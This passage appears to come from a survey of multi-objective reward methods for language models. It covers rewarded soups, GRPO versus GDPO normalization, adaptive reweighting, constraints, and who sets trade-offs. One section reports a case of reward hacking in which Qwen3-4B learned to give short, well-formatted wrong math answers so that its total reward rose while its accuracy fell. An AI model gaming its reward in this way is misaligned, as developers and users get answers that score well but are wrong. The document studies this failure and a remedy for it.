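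The earlier example shows roughly how large the loss can be. Suppose the starting policy produces A and B equally often, and the developer trains it with weights of 0.9 and 0.1 and $\beta = 0.1$. The trained policy will produce A about 95% of the time. A user whose weights are 0.2 and 0.8 will then get an average score of 0.37, whereas B would have given them 0.82.

The comparison assumes that choosing an answer afterwards takes no time or compute and that the starting policy can still produce the answer the user wants. In practice, generating and scoring many candidates takes time. Gans concludes that building the weights into the policy makes sense when the objective is stable or when selection at the time of use takes too much time or compute. It makes less sense when users differ or priorities change.

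### Rewarded soups

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, found a way to postpone the choice without generating many candidates for every prompt. They train one policy for each reward, always from the same starting model, and then average the policies' parameters:

$$\theta_\lambda = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\lambda_i\theta_i, \qquad \lambda_i \ge 0,\quad \sum_i \lambda_i = 1$$

Here $\theta_i$ contains all the parameters of the policy trained on reward $R_i$, and the coefficients $\lambda_i$ set the mixture. A developer can try several mixtures on sample prompts and keep the one that suits the user. The result is a single network, so it takes no more compute to run than any of the originals.

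The standard alternative to rewarded soups is to train a separate policy on each weighted sum of the rewards. With two rewards and weights in steps of 0.1, that takes 11 training runs, compared with 2 for rewarded soups. With three rewards, it takes 66, compared with 3. Testing the averaged policies takes far less computation than training a policy for each set of weights.

It isn't obvious that averaging the parameters of neural networks should produce anything useful, because their outputs are not linear in their parameters. The method depends on two working hypotheses:

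- **Linear mode connectivity:** on every reward, a mixture scores at least as well as the weighted average of the original policies' scores. If two policies score 0.8 and 0.4 on factuality, an equal mixture must score at least 0.6.
- **Pareto optimality:** the mixtures cover the whole Pareto front, so every best available trade-off has a mixture that matches it.

If the Pareto hypothesis holds, then for any user whose own reward is a weighted sum $\sum_i \hat\mu_i R_i$ of the training rewards, some mixture is optimal (the paper's Lemma 1). A policy that maximizes the user's sum must be on the Pareto front, since a policy that beat it on every reward would also have a larger sum. By hypothesis, some mixture earns the same rewards as this policy, so that mixture is also optimal.

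The mixing coefficients in the lemma need not equal the user's weights $\hat\mu_i$. Rame and colleagues work out a simple case in which each reward falls with the squared distance from its own policy's parameters, at a rate $\eta_i$. The best coefficients are then proportional to $\hat\mu_i\eta_i$. If a user weights two rewards equally but one falls four times as fast, the best mixture is 80% of that reward's policy and 20% of the other.

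### How well averaging works

The main language experiments trained LLaMA-7B to write one-sentence summaries, with one reward model for completeness and another for factuality. The summaries changed gradually as the mixture shifted from one policy to the other. For a news story about vigilantes in Malawi, the completeness policy's summary mentioned vampires, the UN and the US embassy, while the factuality policy's summary was only "Malawi vigilante violence has caused widespread panic and death."

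Rame and colleagues compared the mixtures with policies trained on different weighted sums. They measured hypervolume, here the area between the Pareto front and an ideal point, so lower is better. On news, the mixtures scored 0.367 and the costlier method 0.340. On Reddit posts, the figures were 1.176 and 1.186. The cheap method was thus about 8% worse on one dataset and 1% better on the other. (Many later papers, including *PARM* (2025), measure the area on the other side of the front, so there a higher hypervolume is better.)

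The other language tasks are weaker evidence about competing objectives because their reward models all judged whether an answer was adequate and differed mainly in architecture and training. An experiment that averaged four policies therefore showed that the method can handle four rewards, but not that it can reconcile four different goals.

The paper's appendices suggest that this distinction matters, because parameter averaging did best when the rewards were similar. In image captioning, training on the weighted sum of rewards worked better than averaging when one of the two rewards was METEOR, which conflicted with the others. In image generation, results got worse after the team added a reward inversely correlated with image quality. They acknowledge that averaging is likely to do less well when rewards are fully opposed.

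Two explanations are plausible. Policies trained on opposed rewards may move too far apart for their average to work. Even if they stay close, averaging applies one mixing coefficient to every parameter, although the ideal coefficient can differ between parameters. Rame and colleagues bound the loss from using a single coefficient when both rewards are quadratic in the parameters. Let $M$ be the largest ratio between the rates at which the two rewards fall along any parameter. If a user weights both rewards equally and each policy beats the other by the same margin on its own reward, the loss is at most 3% of that margin when $M = 2$ and 17% when $M = 10$.

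Longer training could also push the policies apart, but doubling the number of steps caused no problem in the two tasks the team tried. Even so, *Self-Soupervision* (2026) notes that researchers know of only a few cases where linear mode connectivity holds, including training on different rewards.

### Newer ways to mix policies

Most newer tests of parameter averaging come from teams proposing a replacement, so their comparisons deserve some caution, but they do identify specific weaknesses. In *Evolutionary Soups*, Kong, Staab and colleagues (2026) tested the common shortcut of setting the mixing coefficients equal to the user's weights. On a summarization task, this lost up to 24.7% of the attainable value. Rame and colleagues had found the shortcut close to optimal in image captioning, so how well it works seems to depend on the task.

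Kong and colleagues also argue that one mixture cannot suit every prompt, because safe and risky requests involve different trade-offs. Their method resembles ArmoRM's gate but acts on the policy instead of the reward model. A small network takes the model's internal state at each layer as input and sets how much each specialized policy contributes there. An evolutionary search produces a range of these gating networks, and the system selects the one that best fits the user's weights. They report an improvement of about 20% over other adjustable methods across three tasks. The method requires an extra search after training, and all the specialized components must stay in memory.

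Another option is to combine the policies' predictions instead of their parameters. In multi-objective decoding (MOD), the system adds the specialized policies' log-probabilities for the next token, using the user's weights. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) treats MOD and rewarded soups as two versions of the same process, one mixing outputs and the other parameters. When policies are close together, the two methods give nearly the same result, and Rame and colleagues use this to explain why averaging parameters works. In their captioning test, mixing predictions worked better but required running two networks instead of one.

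In *Merge and Guide*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to both methods. They argue that policies trained on a single reward combine poorly because their training ignored the other objectives, and that MOD needs too much memory because it loads every policy. Their method instead averages policies that were each trained on several objectives. It then averages value models, which estimate how well a partial answer will turn out, and uses the result to steer the merged policy during generation. Xie and colleagues report better trade-offs than earlier methods, but their method requires training more models at the start.

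Reward models can also guide a policy that has had no multi-objective training. In *Simultaneous Multi-objective Alignment Across Verifiable and Non-verifiable Rewards* (2025), a system generates several possible next steps and keeps the one that a reward model for the chosen objective scores highest. This consistently improved the chosen objective, with little change in the others. Users can switch objectives without retraining, but each answer takes longer because the system discards most of the steps it generates.

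## Does splitting the reward solve the aggregation problem or move it?

ArmoRM's gate and the mixtures in rewarded soups still trade one quality off against another, so a skeptic could object that splitting the reward only moves the aggregation problem to a later step. The objection assumes that training or selection needs one ranking of the answers, that turning a reward vector into a ranking loses information or imposes trade-offs, and that people's disagreement about values reappears in the choice of rule for making the ranking.

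Suppose a policy can answer a prompt in three ways, with these invented scores:

| Answer | Brevity | Completeness | Equal-weight average | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

C is on the Pareto front, because A is less complete and B is less brief, but no weighted sum ranks it first. If brevity has weight $w$ and completeness has weight $1-w$, A scores $0.3+0.6w$ and B scores $0.9-0.6w$. These average 0.6 for any $w$, so at least one is 0.6 or more, while C always scores 0.55. A rule that maximizes the lower of the brevity and completeness scores does pick C.

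### Does training need one ranking?

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021) hypothesized in *Reward is enough* that maximizing reward could produce all the abilities associated with intelligence. Their reward is a scalar, which they say can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021) replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that weighted sums can't reach every good solution. If an option lies in a dent in the Pareto front, as C does below the line between A and B, no weights give it the highest score. They added that a scalar can't represent a lexicographic ordering, which compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break ties.

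However, Vamplew and colleagues still need a ranking. Their agent maximizes a utility that captures the desired trade-offs, which they argue a weighted sum may fail to do. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, also say that finding a single policy for several rewards requires an additional rule for trading them off. They study rules that rank policies by the expected total of each reward, and prove that a scalar reward can reproduce such a ranking only if the rule amounts to a weighted sum. Apart from degenerate cases, this excludes lexicographic orderings, rules that maximize the lowest reward, and rules that maximize one reward once another passes a threshold. The proof extends a 1955 theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. He showed that if a group is indifferent between gambles that give each member the same expected utility, the group's utility must be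 a linear combination of its members' utilities.

The theorem restricts language model training less than it seems to, because a developer can set each finished answer's reward to the lowest of its scores. This is an ordinary scalar reward, and C maximizes it. The theorem doesn't cover it because it depends on the scores of individual answers, not on their averages. A policy that chooses A or B at random averages (0.6, 0.6), so a rule based only on averages ranks it above C, even though each answer it gives is lopsided. Skalse and Abate also note that any policy that always responds to a situation in the same way is optimal under some scalar reward. A reward of 1 for C and 0 for everything else would work here, but writing it requires already knowing that C is the right choice.

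The best reply to the premise is that a ranking doesn't have to be complete or the same for everyone. Drago and colleagues allow judges to call two answers incomparable, which produces only a partial order, although developers commonly discard these pairs. *Many Preferences, Few Policies* (2026) proposes a small portfolio of policies to cover many possible weightings, and *Preference Orchestrator* (2025) describes methods that let users supply the weights without retraining.

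These methods postpone the ranking, but showing a user one answer still means choosing it over the others. Jia, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Open Rubric System* that scalar reward models compress many preferences into one opaque score, yet they also train their policy on a single number. In their system, built at Alibaba, a language model compares two answers on each criterion and gives a verdict from −2 to 2. The policy trains on a weighted average of these verdicts.

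### What the optimizer loses

With equal weights, A and B get the same score, although readers could easily tell them apart. The training algorithm can discard more information. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which many developers now use, samples several answers to one prompt and adds up each answer's rewards. It then subtracts the group's mean from each total and divides by the group's standard deviation. The result, called the advantage, determines how strongly training raises or lowers the probability of that answer.

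*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two answers and two yes-or-no rewards. GRPO adds the rewards before normalizing, so the answers' advantages are −0.71 and 0.71 whether their totals are 0 and 1 or 0 and 2. GDPO normalizes each reward separately before adding them, so the better answer's advantage is 0.71 if it earns one reward and 1.41 if it earns both. On competition mathematics, GDPO raised accuracy over GRPO by up to 6.3 points for one small model and 2.3 points for another, while keeping more answers short.

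*BalCapRLa* (Ye, Saveris and colleagues at Apple, 2026) extends the argument from yes-or-no rewards to continuous scores. It proves that, with the other answers in the group held fixed, changing an answer's individual rewards doesn't change its GRPO advantage unless their total changes. Normalizing each reward separately improved the image captions in the paper.

GDPO still forms a weighted sum after normalizing, so training still pushes the policy away from C. If A, B and C form one group with equal weights, GRPO gives A and B advantages of 0.58 each and C −1.15. GDPO's advantages are closer to zero, at 0.11 each for A and B and −0.22 for C, before a final rescaling across the whole batch.

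Normalizing each reward separately also creates trade-offs that no developer chose. In a group of two answers, any difference on a reward, however small, becomes ±0.71. An answer that scores 0.01 higher on brevity therefore ties with one that scores 0.5 higher on completeness.

Developers can put unequal weights on the normalized rewards, but Liu and colleagues found that when one reward is much easier to earn than another, the model often maximizes the easy one regardless of the weights. They got better results by giving the easy reward only after the harder one reached a threshold.

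### When the total rises and the answers get worse

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B on mathematics, with equally weighted rewards for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.445 to 1.973 while accuracy fell from 0.258 to 0.090. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers, which earn two of the three rewards. Once these answers dominated, few groups of sampled answers contained a correct one for training to reinforce. Each reward measured something the developers wanted, so the failure did not require a faulty reward.

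Their remedy, adaptive multi-reward projection (AMRP), recalculates the weights during training. It raises the weight of a reward that lags behind the others, fluctuates or has stopped improving. The table shows scores out of 100, averaged over three mathematics benchmarks.

| Training of Qwen3-4B | Accuracy | Format | Length | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 |
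| Fixed equal weights | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 |
| More weight on fast-improving rewards | 51.2 | 95.6 | 95.5 | 80.7 |
| AMRP | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 |

AMRP had the best accuracy but the lowest average of the three trained models. If format and length share the remaining weight equally, AMRP beats fixed weights only when accuracy gets more than about 51% of the weight, and it beats the method that favors fast-improving rewards only above about 73%. Most people with a math problem would give accuracy that much weight, but they would still have to choose a weighting to say which method won.

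The weights were only one cause of the failure. With the same fixed weights, switching from GRPO to GDPO raised accuracy to 52.5%, closing about two thirds of the gap to AMRP. Keeping GRPO but giving accuracy half the total weight raised accuracy to 45.9%, and a larger share might have raised it further.

The problem was also much milder with the kind of attributes RLHF uses. When Yuan and colleagues trained the same model on HelpSteer2 prompts with ArmoRM's scores for helpfulness, correctness and coherence, AMRP raised the average only from 78.9 to 79.5. Those scores mostly rise together, so there is little to trade off.

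Adjusting the weights during training helps when training has neglected an objective that could still improve, but it can't remove a real conflict between objectives. *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (2025) reports that changing weights consistently beat fixed ones. But two 8-billion-parameter models lost accuracy whenever their answers got shorter, and the method gained little on them. The paper leaves open how to decide which objective should take priority.

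### Rules that block a trade-off

In a weighted sum, a high enough score on one quality can make up for a low score on any other. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a high helpfulness score can therefore hide a serious safety violation, and calls for hard constraints. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) shows in a simple model that under fixed weights, a valuable enough task outweighs a rule of conduct, even if people never reward breaking the rule.

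A threshold can prevent this. If completeness must be at least 0.5, A is excluded and C is the briefest answer left. Raising the threshold to 0.6 leaves only B. Someone still has to choose the threshold, and Brennan and colleagues warn that a mistaken prohibition can also do harm.

Constrained training often enforces a threshold only on average. *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* (Li, Ju and Shroff, 2026) analyzes a version in which the policy maximizes a weighted sum of some rewards, while the expected value of each remaining reward must reach a minimum. The algorithm gives each constraint a multiplier, which acts as a weight on that reward and increases while the policy violates the constraint. The policy is therefore still maximizing a weighted sum at every step.

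Suppose the goal is to maximize brevity while keeping average completeness at 0.5 or more. Ignoring the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, the best solution is to give answer A two thirds of the time and B one third. Average brevity is then 0.7, which beats C's 0.55, and average completeness is exactly 0.5. The multiplier on the completeness constraint settles at 1, which weights brevity and completeness equally. But A's own completeness is below 0.5, so two thirds of the answers miss the threshold. To exclude A, the system has to check each answer, as Jia and colleagues do with pass-or-fail tests for requirements that a program can verify.

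Other rules penalize lopsided answers without setting a threshold. *Projection Optimization* (2025) borrows a family of them from social choice theory:

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i r_i^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}$$

At $p=1$ this is the weighted sum, and lower values of $p$ give low scores more influence. With equal weights in the example, A and B still win at $p=0.5$, but C wins at $p=0.25$. The developer has to choose $p$ as well as the weights.

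Evidence is mixed on whether models train well with such rules. In molecule design, *C-MORAL* (2026) found that averaging the rewards sacrificed some properties, while non-linear rules kept all of them within safe limits. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that several non-linear rules consistently made performance worse with PPO, an older reinforcement learning algorithm. The results may differ because that paper applied at least one of its rules to the training losses instead of the rewards, which clashed with PPO's limit on the size of each update.

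### Whose weights?

Now suppose two users accept every score in the table, but one gives brevity a weight of 0.8 and completeness 0.2, while the other does the reverse.

| Answer | User who wants brevity | User who wants completeness | Average | Worse-off user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| C | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

Maximizing average satisfaction favors A or B, while protecting the worse-off user favors C. More accurate reward models would not settle which goal to choose, because the users already agree on the scores.

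Pooling two users' comparisons hides their disagreement. If one user ranks three answers A, C, B and the other ranks them B, C, A, they disagree on every pair, and a Bradley–Terry model fitted to both users' choices would give all three answers the same reward. Those rewards would not show that A and B are each one user's first choice or that C is a compromise. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) describes the same failure with one user who wants formal answers and another who wants casual ones.

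Filtering out disagreement, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, would go further and delete all three pairs. Bao and colleagues argue that such filtering teaches models to imitate a consensus that doesn't exist.

Serving each user separately avoids the compromise, since both can then have 0.78. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) learns a set of features that everyone shares and separate weights for each person. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (2026) splits each person's weights into a part common to the population and a personal deviation. Setting the deviations to zero leaves a single pooled model, so researchers can measure what is lost by pooling. The weights can be negative, so the model can represent a quality that one user wants and another dislikes.

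Personal weights help some people more than others. In tests reported in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025), some participants preferred the personalized answer almost every time and others were close to indifferent, possibly because the system could vary only a few attributes. Personal weights also can't settle conflicts that involve third parties. If a user wants instructions for harming someone else, an answer matched to that user's weights ignores what the victim would want.

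The methods differ in who makes the trade-off and when:

| Method | Who or what sets the trade-off | When |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | Annotators, guided by the developer's instructions | Before training |
| Fine-grained RLHF | Developers, who pick weights by trial | Before each training run |
| ArmoRM | People and GPT-4, through the comparisons that train the gate | Before policy training |
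| RLBFF | Annotators, whose comments supply the principles, and developers, who filter them | Before training |
| GDPO | Developers' weights and the spread of scores in each group | During training |
| AMRP | A formula that developers wrote | During training |
| Constrained RLHF | Developers, who set weights and thresholds | Before training |
| Open Rubric System | Written guidelines from experts and an automated search | Before training |
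| Rewarded soups | Whoever picks the mixture | After training |
| Personal weights | Each user, within the features that developers provide | After training |

Changing the trade-off in standard RLHF means collecting new comparisons. Explicit weights are easier to inspect and dispute, because anyone who disagrees with the weights in fine-grained RLHF can propose different numbers and train a policy to test them. Jia and colleagues' system lets experts edit the written priorities for a field such as programming without retraining the judge. But an automated search revised the system's general guidelines to agree with about 2,000 human preference labels, so overall judgments of answers also shaped the priorities in them.

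Seeing the weights doesn't give the people affected any authority over them. *Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment for Language Models* (2025) calls the choice of weights "often subjective," and Bao and colleagues say that multi-objective methods preserve trade-offs "but not legitimacy." Among the methods in the table, only rewarded soups and personal weights can let users set the trade-off directly, but developers still choose which qualities users can weigh.
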